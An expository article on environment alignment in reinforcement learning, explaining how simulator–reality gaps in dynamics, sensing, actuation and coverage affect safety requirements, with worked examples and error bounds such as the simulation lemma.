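# Environment Alignment: Requirements for Matching Training and Deployment Environments in Reinforcement Learning

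## Reinforcement learning, simulators and requirements

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, drones, vehicles and industrial machinery. The agent usually learns in a separate training environment, most often a computer simulation, before it works in the real one. Environment alignment is the degree to which the training environment matches the real one in the respects that affect the system's requirements, especially its safety requirements. This differs from "AI alignment" in the usual sense, which is the problem of giving AI systems goals that agree with human values. A drone whose goal agrees with human values can still crash because the simulator it learned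 in had no gusts of wind.

Environment alignment uses reinforcement learning to describe environments mathematically. It uses requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system must achieve and under what conditions, to explain what matching the training and deployment environments is supposed to ensure.

### The agent and its environment

For a drone that has to hover above a marked point, the *state* is everything about the drone and its surroundings that affects what happens next: position, speed, tilt, wind, battery charge and the wear on each motor. The drone has no direct access to the full state. The *observation* is what its camera, satellite receiver and motion sensors deliver at a given moment. The *action* is the thrust command to each motor. The *transition* function describes the physics by giving the probability of each possible next state,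 given the present state and the action. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to states and actions, such as one point for every step within a metre of the mark and minus a hundred for a collision. The *policy* is the rule the agent learns for mapping what it has observed to what it does.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how robots move from simulation to the real world, collect these parts in a single tuple:

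M = (𝒮, 𝒜, 𝒯, ℛ, 𝒵, 𝒪, γ)

𝒮 is the set of states, 𝒜 the set of actions, 𝒯 the transition function, ℛ the reward function, 𝒵 the set of possible observations, 𝒪 the sensor model that links states to observations, and γ the discount factor, discussed below. Together they define a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives elements of 𝒵 and has to infer the state from them. Perfect sensors would reveal the state directly, but Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that almost no real system has them. Unmeasured wear on a robot's joints or build-up in a pipe, for example, appears to the agent as randomness or as a slow drift in how the world responds. The agent therefore keeps a *belief*,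 a probability distribution over states that it updates from past observations and actions, and uses it to choose its actions.

Training is a search for the policy π that maximises the expected discounted return:

π* = arg max over π of 𝔼[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. At γ = 0.9 it has less than 0.003%, so the hundred-point penalty for a collision a hundred steps ahead shrinks to a few thousandths of a point, and the drone will learn next to nothing from it.

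The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over what the training environment produces, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. A wind that never occurs in training therefore has no weight in the average. The policy is not part of the tuple, so engineers can move it from one POMDP to another with the same types of observation and action, as they do when they deploy it.

### Why training happens in a simulator

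Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and a real robot is slow to provide them because it runs in real time. It also costs money and needs people to watch it and set it upright when it falls. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. Aljalbout and colleagues credit this with enabling four-legged robots to cross rough ground and racing drones to beat human champions. A simulator also lets researchers repeat an experiment under identical conditions, which a physical test site cannot do exactly. Outside robotics, trials can be even slower. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems in which a single step takes from an hour to several months, and there is often only one copy of the system to learn on.

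Training on a physical machine is also dangerous, because an agent acts more or less at random at first and nearly every machine can damage itself or its surroundings. A crash in simulation does no physical damage. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) gives the usual view that the trials need not take place in the real world, but that the virtual world replacing it directly shapes the agent's decisions.

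In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought good simulators were rare for the systems industry cared about, and gave data-centre cooling as an example too complex to model properly. Without a simulator, the agent has to learn either on the real system, behaving safely throughout, or from logs left by an earlier controller. Those logs are also a training environment with omissions, because a well-run plant seldom breaks its safety limits and its records therefore contain few examples of violations.

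*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes a typical arrangement at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. An agent learns to correct how the Proton Synchrotron splits its beam. The researchers built two environments with the same interface. The first interpolates between pre-computed simulations, which makes training fast, and each episode ends when the beam is right or after 100 steps. The second connects to the accelerator, and the only difference at the interface is that the state comes from measured beam profiles. The researchers hope that strategies will carry over even though the two environments differ in absolute terms, but a shared interface does not show whether they do.

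### Requirements and the world they concern

Whether the differences are harmless depends on what the system is for, and requirements engineering has a compact way to express this. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in the 1990s, chiefly in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). In her account of that paper, Zave says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". She and Jackson used the word more narrowly than reinforcement learning researchers, who also call a simulator an environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project, which includes the deployment environment but not the simulator.

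Their relation reads:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, which states what the machine must do at its interface with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and the commands it issues. D stands for the domain assumptions, statements about the world that hold however the machine behaves. Together, D and S must guarantee R. These letters are unrelated to the script letters of the POMDP. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E where later authors write D, and illustrates the relation with a lift.

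The requirement is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The machine can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor. But the lift has some fixed properties: the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor's starting, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts upwards another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification can be simple: start the motor, wait for the sensor to come on, then stop the motor. The car then comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. One purpose of a specification is to let a programmer implement it without knowing facts like the 8 inches. That figure is in the requirements document, where a lift engineer can read it and object to it.

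Jackson warns that software can satisfy its specification and still lead to disaster if the reasoning about the environment was wrong. The standard teaching example is Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Two of the 70 people on board died. The requirement, R, is that an airliner's reverse thrust should work on the ground and stay locked in the air. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the A320's reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift, needed either the same compression or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots. This logic relies on the domain assumption that an aircraft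 will meet these conditions almost as soon as it lands.

That evening the crew had heard warnings of wind shear and came in about 20 knots fast, with a strong tailwind, banking to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The flight recorder registered the left gear's touchdown nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the pilots had held the reverser levers at full for about five seconds, but they had no way to override the lock. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining 1,275 metres. The software had met its specification, but R failed because D was false.

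*Gathering Requirements* (Kang and Kaestner, 2023), a lecture for the Carnegie Mellon course Machine Learning in Production, explains the accident in these terms but simplifies it. In the lecture, the reversers stayed locked because the wheels failed to turn on the wet surface, whereas in the official account the reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, among them landing with more tailwind than the manual allowed when they could still have gone around, and said that the design also affected their actions. The logical point still holds, because the crew's errors produced a kind of landing that the assumption had left out. The Commission also asked the manufacturer to look into an emergency override.

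### When training produces the specification

In a reinforcement learning system, the policy takes the place of S and maps sensor signals to commands across the same interface. Developers use an optimiser to find the policy through trials in the training environment, rather than deriving it from D and R. The reward serves as a numerical stand-in for R.

Suppose engineers train a controller for Jackson's lift in a simulator, with a reward for stopping level with the floor. If the simulated car coasts 8 inches, training should yield a policy that cuts the motor 0.25 inches after the sensor comes on. If it coasts 6 inches, the policy will cut the motor after 2.25 inches. If the engineers install this second policy in the real lift, where the car coasts 8 inches, the car will stop two inches past the floor, leaving a step that passengers could trip over. The controller's timing now depends on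 the domain assumption that the car coasts 6 inches, but no requirements document states this assumption, and a lift engineer would not find it by inspecting the neural network's weights.

A simulator's source code contains the values of the quantities it models, which is a good reason to keep the code under review. However, the code does not record the assumptions implied by what the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators rarely model the battery, although a battery's voltage drops under load and with age, reducing the motors' torque. Omitting the battery amounts to assuming that the motors always deliver the torque the policy commands, and no line of code contains that assumption. A reader also cannot tell from the code which of its many parameters a particular policy has come to depend on.

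Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, make the same diagnosis for machine learning in general: when data determine S, D tends to stay implicit in the data. Their example is an automatic braking system with a pedestrian detector, which does not use reinforcement learning. They took a detector trained on a general collection of photographs and ran it in a driving simulator. It detected adults fairly reliably, but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. After further training on 1,000 annotated examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in the previously failed scenarios fell from 100% to zero in normal weather. The scenarios were few, simple and all simulated, so the figures are weak evidence about real streets, but the example shows how training data can hide an assumption that nobody chose, in this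 case that pedestrians are tall.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the agent's own actions determine which parts of the environment it encounters, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward there. Research on autonomous cyber defence, in which agents learn to protect computer networks, has encountered this problem in software-only environments. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an environment that does not reflect the structure and constraints of the real problem may produce agents that do well in training but lack the capabilities the real task requires.

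D′ denotes the assumptions that hold in the training environment, and π denotes the trained policy. Good results in training are evidence that D′, π ⊨ R, but not proof, because a policy with an excellent average return may still violate R once in ten thousand runs, and the reward may express R badly. The engineers need D, π ⊨ R. A poor reward or too little training can prevent this even if D′ and D are identical. Those faults lie outside environment alignment, which concerns the step from D′ to D.

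The training and deployment environments need not be identical for a policy to work in deployment. A lift policy that measured the car's speed and corrected for it could cope with a range of coasting distances. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a simulator cannot replicate the real world exactly, and does not need to if the policy is robust to the remaining differences.

### What environment alignment covers

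Engineers often use a safety case to show that a system is fit for release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) finds that safety cases are hard to construct for reinforcement learning components because of the technique's inherent uncertainty. The paper proposes SAFE-RL, a framework to help engineers develop, validate and safely deploy systems that contain these components, and demonstrates it in three applications on small autonomous vehicles. A safety case based on simulator results must also give some reason to believe that the results will hold outside the simulator, and environment alignment is part of that reason.

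From here on, environment alignment means the match between the training and deployment environments in the respects on which the system's requirements depend. An unsuitable algorithm is therefore a separate problem, which can occur even in a perfect simulator. Alignment also depends on which requirement is being considered. For example, a lift simulator that models coasting distance correctly but has no passengers may be well aligned for the requirement that the car stop level with the floor, yet useless for the requirement that the doors never close on anyone.

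## What it means for training and deployment environments to match

Roboticists call the difference between a simulated environment and the real one the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as many smaller gaps with separate causes, and consider it a mistake to treat them as one. A simulator can have accurate physics and unrealistic cameras, or the reverse. An engineer has to know where the two environments differ and which differences could affect safety.

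### Where the two environments can differ

The *dynamics* are the physics that the transition function describes. Most robot simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real links bend and vibrate under load. To save computing time, they also reduce contact between two objects to a few points with a simple friction rule, whereas real surfaces deform, stick and slip. A robot that learned to grasp under such a rule may let real objects slip from its fingers. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, warns that these shortcuts can produce motion that looks plausible but doesn't match what happens on a real robot.

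Some errors in the dynamics are wrong numbers, such as a friction coefficient that is too low, which engineers can correct by measurement. Others are missing mechanisms. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, notes that changing the numbers cannot fix a model that leaves out a twisting cable or a soft pad on a gripper. It gives the example of a hypothetical fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots grip the handle correctly and then stall. When engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the robot approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it easily, so the fault is probably in the simulated drawer rather than in the robot's vision or grip. Force measurements then reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks.

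Differences in *sensing* concern the sensor model, 𝒪. Simulated depth cameras tend to return clean distances, while real ones leave holes at the edges of objects. Many simulators also add random noise of a fixed size. Real noise varies with distance, temperature and motion, and an error in one reading often persists into the next. A policy trained on simulated noise may therefore fail on real noise. For example, averaging a hundred independent readings cuts the noise to a tenth, but it does not reduce an error they all share.

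*Actuation* covers everything between the policy's command and the resulting motion. A typical simulated motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and exactly. A real motor lags, its gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter commands in ways that the robot's builders cannot inspect. This mismatch makes the robot's movements jerky, delayed or unstable, especially at high speed. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds travels half a metre before a correction takes effect. In the POMDP, delay is part of the transition function, so the state has to include the commands that the machine has received but not yet carried out.

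The relative importance of these differences varies by system. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a field study of a small autonomous boat that collects floating waste, found that a better model of actuation improved the policy's robustness more than a finer model of sensor noise. The researchers caution against applying that ranking to other systems. They instead recommend their procedure of isolating each source of error and ranking the sources by how strongly the policy reacts to them.

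Aljalbout and colleagues use the term *system design* for differences that come from how engineers build and connect a system. Radio links lose messages in reality but seldom in simulation, and the control software may run at a different rate than in simulation. Real robots also have protective measures that simulators usually lack, such as virtual walls, which are software limits on where the robot may move. A policy may not react properly to a safety mechanism that was absent from its training. Adding a safeguard shortly before release therefore changes the environment, and engineers have to check how the policy behaves when the safeguard activates.

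The survey classes other people under dynamics because, from the policy's perspective, they help determine the next state. Simulators usually represent people as simple figures with preset movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy may exploit these inaccuracies. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, for example, a delivery robot can drive straight at them without penalty. The same problem arises with other drivers and robots. Unlike a friction coefficient, people also change their behaviour in response to the machine, so releasing it can make a previously accurate model of them inaccurate.

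Finally, the two environments can differ in their *starting conditions* and in how often each condition occurs. A simulator can begin each episode by placing an object at an exact position with a preset speed, which nobody can do in a real warehouse. The robot then meets different situations, in different proportions, from those it trained on. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the symptom as a real-world evaluation that differs strongly from the simulated one. Because the POMDP tuple contains no probabilities for the starting state, two environments with identical tuples can still produce different results. *Physical AI* treats this mismatch as a separate gap, which shows up as failures concentrated on unfamiliar objects, layouts or starting positions. The same survey also includes differences in what counts as success, which overlap with the problem of a badly chosen reward. For example,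 a simulator may count a task as successful when the robot pushes a part to the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture.

### Measuring the gaps

Aljalbout and colleagues put the main components of the reality gap into two formulas:

G_dyn = 𝔼 over real (s, a) of [ Div( 𝒯_sim(· | s, a) ‖ 𝒯_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = 𝔼 over real s of [ Div( 𝒪_sim(· | s) ‖ 𝒪_real(· | s) ) ]

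G_dyn is the dynamics gap. 𝒯(· | s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a is taken in state s, and Div is any measure of how far apart two distributions are, equal to zero when they are identical. The formula compares the simulated and real distributions for each pair of state and action, then averages over the pairs that occur in the real environment. The perception gap, G_perc, does the same for the distribution of sensor readings in each state.

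Because the dynamics gap is an average, it can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose Div is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, which ranges from 0 to 1. One driving simulator is slightly wrong everywhere, with a distance of 0.01. Another is perfect except during emergency braking, which accounts for one step in a thousand, where it is completely wrong, with a distance of 1. The first simulator has a dynamics gap of 0.01, and the second has a gap of only 0.001. The average also depends on the policy, since a cautious driver brakes hard less often than a reckless one, but the formula does not specify which policy to use.

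The performance gap compares results. If J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π, then

G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The reality gap depends only on the two environments, while the performance gap also depends on the policy. For example, a lift controller that corrects for the car's speed can have a small performance gap even if the coasting distance is wrong in the training environment, whereas a controller with fixed timing will have a large one.

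Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer from simulation to reality as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap between the two. A drone that never leaves the ground would literally satisfy this definition, since it earns no reward in either environment. The size of the gap is therefore informative only alongside performance in each environment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, similarly recommends that researchers report safety and capability together, because a very conservative system could otherwise appear safe by refusing tasks or stopping early.

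### Why an exact copy is neither possible nor necessary

Aljalbout and colleagues identify chaos as one obstacle to copying the deployment environment exactly. In turbulent air, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the prediction fails, even if the equations are perfect. Some quantities, such as friction, are hard to measure and change as parts wear. A more accurate simulation also takes more computing time, so the agent can run fewer trials.

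An inexact simulator can be good enough because a policy that observes the results of its actions can correct for many errors without identifying their cause. If a drone's motors are 10% weaker than in the simulator, it sinks below the target height, and a policy that measures height will increase the thrust. Control theory gives this an exact form for simple linear systems. *Physical AI* reproduces the standard result that feedback multiplies a disturbance by

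1 / (1 + L)

where L is the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the controller reacts to an error. At L = 9, a tenth of the disturbance remains. Feedback tolerates delay much less well, however, because a late correction can arrive when the error has already reversed and then make it worse. A simulator for such a controller can therefore afford to be somewhat wrong about motor strength, but needs to be more careful about timing.

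*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for sensing. Its policy uses raw ultrasound images to steer a probe on a robot arm towards a chosen view of the body. The policy repeatedly moves the probe and sees how the image changes, so the same movement has to change the relevant image features in the same way in both environments. Designers of ultrasound simulators have usually tried to make each image look real, but a simulator could draw convincing blood vessels and still shift them too far across the image whenever the probe moves.

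Qian and colleagues express the effect as a bound on the probe's distance from its target, e, at the next step. In simplified notation it reads:

e_next ≤ (ρ + k) · e + β

In the simulator, each step multiplies the typical error by ρ, which is less than 1. The term k represents mismatch that grows with the probe's movement, and β covers errors that do not depend on movement, such as a fixed offset in the image. With β alone, the probe settles near the target but not exactly on it. If ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 millimetres, the remaining error is at most 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 millimetres. Adding k = 0.1 doubles that limit to 5 millimetres. If k is 0.2 or more, ρ + k is at least 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that the probe settles.

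Qian and colleagues trained a policy only in simulation, and it succeeded in 390 of 400 attempts on a real robot across four target views. When they deliberately increased the movement-dependent mismatch, success in the simulator and success on the robot diverged. The analysis applies only close to the target, and the trials used a phantom, an artificial stand-in for a patient, so the results provide little evidence about scanning people. They do show that images can look realistic individually and still be a poor basis for control.

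A less accurate model can produce a better controller. Aljalbout and colleagues review work in which models that were most accurate near high-reward behaviour led to better control than models with uniform accuracy. *Physical AI* describes an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2025) in which a robot learned to push objects using camera images from both simulation and reality. Improving the physics helped more than improving the images, and a modest visual difference between the two sources also helped. A later analysis attributes the benefit of this visual difference partly to the policy's ability to distinguish the two sources and apply the right physics to each. The benefit depends on having real training data as well, so it doesn't justify careless graphics when a simulator is the only source of training data.

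### Four criteria for a match

If an exact copy is unnecessary, engineers need a weaker standard that still protects them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, define four such standards, in order of strength. They write about simulators learned from data, but the definitions apply to any simulator. For simplicity, they assume that the agent sees the full state and that the reward is known, which leaves out sensing errors. Including those errors would require comparing observations as well as states.

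*Trajectory matching* is the strongest form of matching. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run. For every policy in a set Π, the simulator and the real environment must produce nearly the same distribution of trajectories over some number of steps. If the distributions are identical, every reward that depends on the trajectory has the same distribution of returns in both environments. Dann and colleagues associate this with the ideal of a "digital twin", a simulator that an observer could not distinguish from the real system, and regard it as infeasible for large or continuous state spaces.

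*One-step matching* requires the two environments to give nearly the same distribution over next states for the same state and action. In practice, researchers average the differences between these distributions over chosen state-action pairs, as in the dynamics gap.

For *policy-value matching*, only the expected return has to agree:

| J_real(π) − J_sim(π) | ≤ ε for every policy π in Π

Here ε is the permitted error. The condition limits the performance gap for every policy in a set. *Optimal-value matching* requires only that the highest achievable returns in the simulator and in reality be close.

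Each criterion implies the next one down. Trajectories consist of single steps, so environments whose trajectories agree for all policies also agree in their responses at every state that those policies reach. If the responses agree, the rewards along the way agree on average, and hence so do the values. And if every policy has nearly the same value in both environments, the best values must be close too. Small errors can grow on the way down, because they compound over many steps. Dann and colleagues give an upper bound on the error in value equal to the largest one-step error, measured as a total variation distance, multiplied by

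R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000. A one-step error of 0.001 could therefore shift a policy's value by as much as 10, on a scale where the maximum is 100.

If the one-step responses agree for every state and action, the trajectories agree as well, so one-step matching and trajectory matching are largely equivalent when they cover the whole environment. They can differ when a test covers only part of it. For example, matching the trajectories of one policy doesn't show whether the environments agree in states that the policy never visits.

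Aljalbout and colleagues note that the resistance of a block on a table to a push may come from its mass, its friction or both. Suppose the real block weighs 2 kilograms and has a friction coefficient of 0.3, while the simulated one weighs 1 kilogram and has a coefficient of 0.6. Pushing either block at a steady speed takes about 5.9 newtons, so the simulator is accurate for any policy that pushes slowly. But lifting the real block takes about 19.6 newtons, compared with 9.8 for the simulated one. A policy that learned to lift in this simulator would fail on the real block, even though the simulator reproduced the pushing data perfectly.

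Optimal-value matching is too weak to ensure transfer. For example, a robot might have two routes to its destination, a corridor worth 10 points and a staircase worth 2, but train in a simulator that swaps these values. The best achievable value is 10 in both environments, so the criterion holds exactly, but an agent trained in the simulator will take the stairs in reality and earn 2. Dann and colleagues state more generally that two environments can have the same optimal value but no near-optimal policy in common.

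Dann and colleagues use the example of a television playing static in the background to show why trajectory matching can be too strict. The static is highly random but has no effect on the task. A simulator that omits it fails trajectory matching badly because it reproduces none of the noise. Yet every policy has the same value with or without the static, so the simulator meets the policy-value criterion perfectly. A model of limited size trained to predict everything may even distort the dynamics that matter in order to fit the static. Dann and colleagues therefore recommend judging accuracy in the states that relevant policies visit and giving more weight to errors that affect value.

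The example relies on two conditions that an engineer would have to check. First, the policy must ignore the static. A neural network that receives the whole camera image may not do so, particularly if it never saw static in training, and the screen then affects the robot's behaviour. Second, the reward must cover the outcomes the engineer cares about. If a robot earns points only for delivering parcels, a person who walks behind it may be as irrelevant to its return as the television. A simulator without that person could satisfy policy-value matching for every policy without showing whether the robot reverses into people.

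If Π contains only the policies that engineers have already tried, it may leave out the one that training produces next. Training searches for any policy that scores well in the simulator, including policies that earn reward from the simulator's errors.

### Equal return does not mean equal safety

Even for a single policy, the same average return can correspond to very different risks. Suppose that a delivery robot receives 1 point for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision and 0 for giving up, with no discounting:

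| | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 85% | 89% |
| Collides | 1% | 5% |
| Gives up | 14% | 6% |
| Average return | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The performance gap is zero even though the robot collides five times as often in reality, because the additional deliveries cancel out the additional collisions. Success rates have a similar weakness. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that two policies with the same success rate may fail in different ways, and that some kinds of failure are critical in deployment.

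A larger collision penalty can make the difference between the simulator and reality easier to see in the average return. If a collision subtracts 100 points in this example, the average return is −0.15 in the simulator and −4.11 in reality. But the averages can still hide differences in rare events. Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 85% of runs and collides in one in a million, while the real robot succeeds in 94.99% and collides in one in a thousand. Both average 0.8499, even though the real robot collides a thousand times as often.

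Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem persists even when every policy has the right value. Their example has a single state and two actions. Action *a* always yields zero in both environments. Action *b* always yields zero in the simulator, but in the true environment its returns are spread evenly between −2 and 2, as happens when it pays 1 or −1 on the toss of a coin at each step and γ is ½. All policies have an average return of zero in both environments, so policy-value matching holds exactly. But the worst tenth of the outcomes of always choosing *b* averages −1.8 in the true environment and 0 in the simulator. An agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes should choose *a*, but it can't learn this in the simulator because both actions have the same returns there.

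Kastner and colleagues show that matching values is sufficient in general only for objectives that depend solely on the average return. They propose matching the whole distribution of returns for every policy, which they prove is sufficient for any measure of risk. Matching the whole distribution is intractable in general, so they offer a practical version that matches selected features of it. Even a complete match may be too coarse for safety, because the distribution of returns does not distinguish a collision from a late delivery if the reward deducts one point for each.

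A more direct solution is to compare the safety quantity itself. Engineers can assign each run a cost of 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it does not. The average cost is then the probability of a collision, p(π), and policy-value matching applied to this cost becomes:

| p_real(π) − p_sim(π) | ≤ ε for every policy π in Π

The permitted error has to be small relative to the requirement. If the requirement allows one collision in 10,000 runs, a simulator that is accurate only to within one percentage point cannot show that a policy meets it, even if the policy never collides in simulation. The direction of the error also matters, because a simulator that exaggerates the collision rate may waste effort and make the policy overcautious, but it does not make an unsafe policy look safe.

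The quantity also needs a unit, since rates per run are hard to compare if simulated runs last one minute and real ones last an hour. *Towards Safe World Models* lists what studies should state to be comparable, including the hazard, the amount of exposure to it and the time horizon. If the requirements mention near misses, injuries or property damage, each needs its own quantity.

### Fidelity and coverage

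A simulator can give the right collision rate in every condition and still give the wrong overall rate if its mix of conditions differs from that of the deployment environment. Suppose a delivery vehicle collides in 0.1% of trips on dry roads and 4% of trips on wet ones, and its simulator reproduces both figures exactly. If 5% of the simulated trips are on wet roads, the simulator's overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%. In a city where 40% of trips are on wet roads, the overall rate is about 1.7%, more than five times as high.

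*Fidelity* is how closely the training environment reproduces the deployment environment's responses under given conditions. *Coverage* is how much of the range of operating conditions and their combinations occurs in training or testing. In the example, fidelity for the collision rate is perfect, but wet roads are under-represented. This under-representation also affects what the agent learns, because training maximises an average and rare conditions contribute little to it. Combinations matter because a test programme with rainy days and dry nights covers rain and darkness but not rain at night.

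A simulator can also have high coverage but low fidelity. For example, it may draw rain on the windscreen without reducing the tyres' grip. It then covers wet weather, but the vehicle learns nothing about braking on a wet road. Learning this requires both rainy scenes and a tyre model that accounts for wet roads, and improving one does not make up for lacking the other.

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated tests for driving policies, separates generalization to new situations from simulator fidelity. It pairs each route that has an unfamiliar situation with one that has a familiar situation, at the same location and with the same traffic. Both routes run in the same simulator, so its inaccuracies are largely the same for each, and a difference in score indicates how well the policy handles something new. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that the scores carry over to real roads, which would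 depend on the simulator's fidelity.

The two properties also interact when a simulator comes from data. Dann and colleagues measure coverage with a constant, κ, which limits how much more often a relevant policy may encounter a state and action than they occur in the data. Their bound on the error in a policy's value has the form:

| J_real(π) − J_sim(π) | ≤ C · κ · (average one-step error on the data)

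C depends on the rewards and the environment. If the policy spends 20% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 200. The simulator's predictions about the policy might then be badly wrong even if its average error is small. If the situations never occur in the data, no finite κ exists and the guarantee no longer holds. In the drawer example, thousands more records of ordinary drawers would not have revealed the damper.

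A claim that two environments match is incomplete unless it specifies the safety quantity, the policies and the conditions. For a delivery drone, the claim might be that, with a given policy, in winds of up to 10 metres per second and with parcels of up to 2 kilograms, the probability of a collision per flight differs between the simulator and reality by at most one in 100,000. If that probability is an average over all flights, the claim must also specify how often different wind speeds and parcel weights occur. A claim about one policy is easier to test than a claim about every policy that training could produce, but the test establishes less. *Physical AI* notes that agreement between a simulator and reality holds for the policies and conditions in which it has been measured, and that engineers must check it again when either changes. Retraining the drone changes its policy, so engineers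 must repeat the check even if the simulator has stayed the same.

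## How a mismatch leads to unsafe behaviour

How dangerous a mismatch between simulator and reality is depends on how the error spreads through a run, and on whether training or the safety equipment relies on the part of the simulator that is wrong. An engineer can therefore measure a mismatch without knowing how dangerous it is.

### Small errors accumulate

Dann and colleagues derive their bound on the error in a policy's value from the simulation lemma, a standard result from 2002 work on exploration. The lemma considers one policy running in two environments with the same rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two environments' next-state distributions for any state and action, and let V_real(s) and V_sim(s) be the policy's expected discounted returns from state s in the real and simulated environments.

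In either environment, the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state, s′. Subtracting one value from the other cancels the rewards:

V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ ( 𝔼_real[V_real(s′)] − 𝔼_sim[V_sim(s′)] )

The subscript on 𝔼 shows which environment produces s′. Adding and subtracting 𝔼_real[V_sim(s′)] splits the right-hand side into two parts:

γ 𝔼_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)] + γ ( 𝔼_real[V_sim(s′)] − 𝔼_sim[V_sim(s′)] )

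The first part is the same gap one step later, so it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest gap at any state. The second part averages a single function over two distributions. The function stays between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), and the distributions disagree about at most ε of their probability, so this part is at most γεR_max/(1 − γ). Therefore Δ ≤ γΔ + γεR_max/(1 − γ), and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

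Δ ≤ γεR_max / (1 − γ)²

In the earlier example, where γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and R_max = 1, the extra factor of γ lowers the largest possible gap from 10 to 9.9. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a single error can eliminate all the remaining return, and it can occur on any of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that contribute significantly to the return.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma overstates the gap when errors are large, because it counts the same probability as lost several times over. They track how much probability the two environments still have in common instead. For R_max = 1, this gives the exact worst case:

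1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

At ε = 0.001, the exact worst-case gap is 9.0, slightly below the lemma's bound of 9.9. At ε = 0.02, the exact worst-case gap is 66, but the lemma's bound is 198, which is meaningless on a scale of 100.

The same reasoning applies to accidents. Two distributions at a distance of at most ε share at least 1 − ε of their probability, and each further step preserves at least that fraction of what they still shared. After H steps, the two environments have at least (1 − ε)^H in common. If the state records whether a collision has happened yet, the probabilities of a collision within H steps can differ by at most

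1 − (1 − ε)^H

For ε = 0.001 and H = 500 (ten seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second), this is 39 percentage points. A 1% collision rate in the simulator therefore guarantees only that the real rate is below about 40%.

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is exact with an example that can be restated in terms of a robot. A simulated robot earns one point per step forever, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is 100. The real robot is identical except that it has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down permanently at each step, which lowers its value to about 91. The gap can be this large only if every error leads to a breakdown and the robot never recovers.

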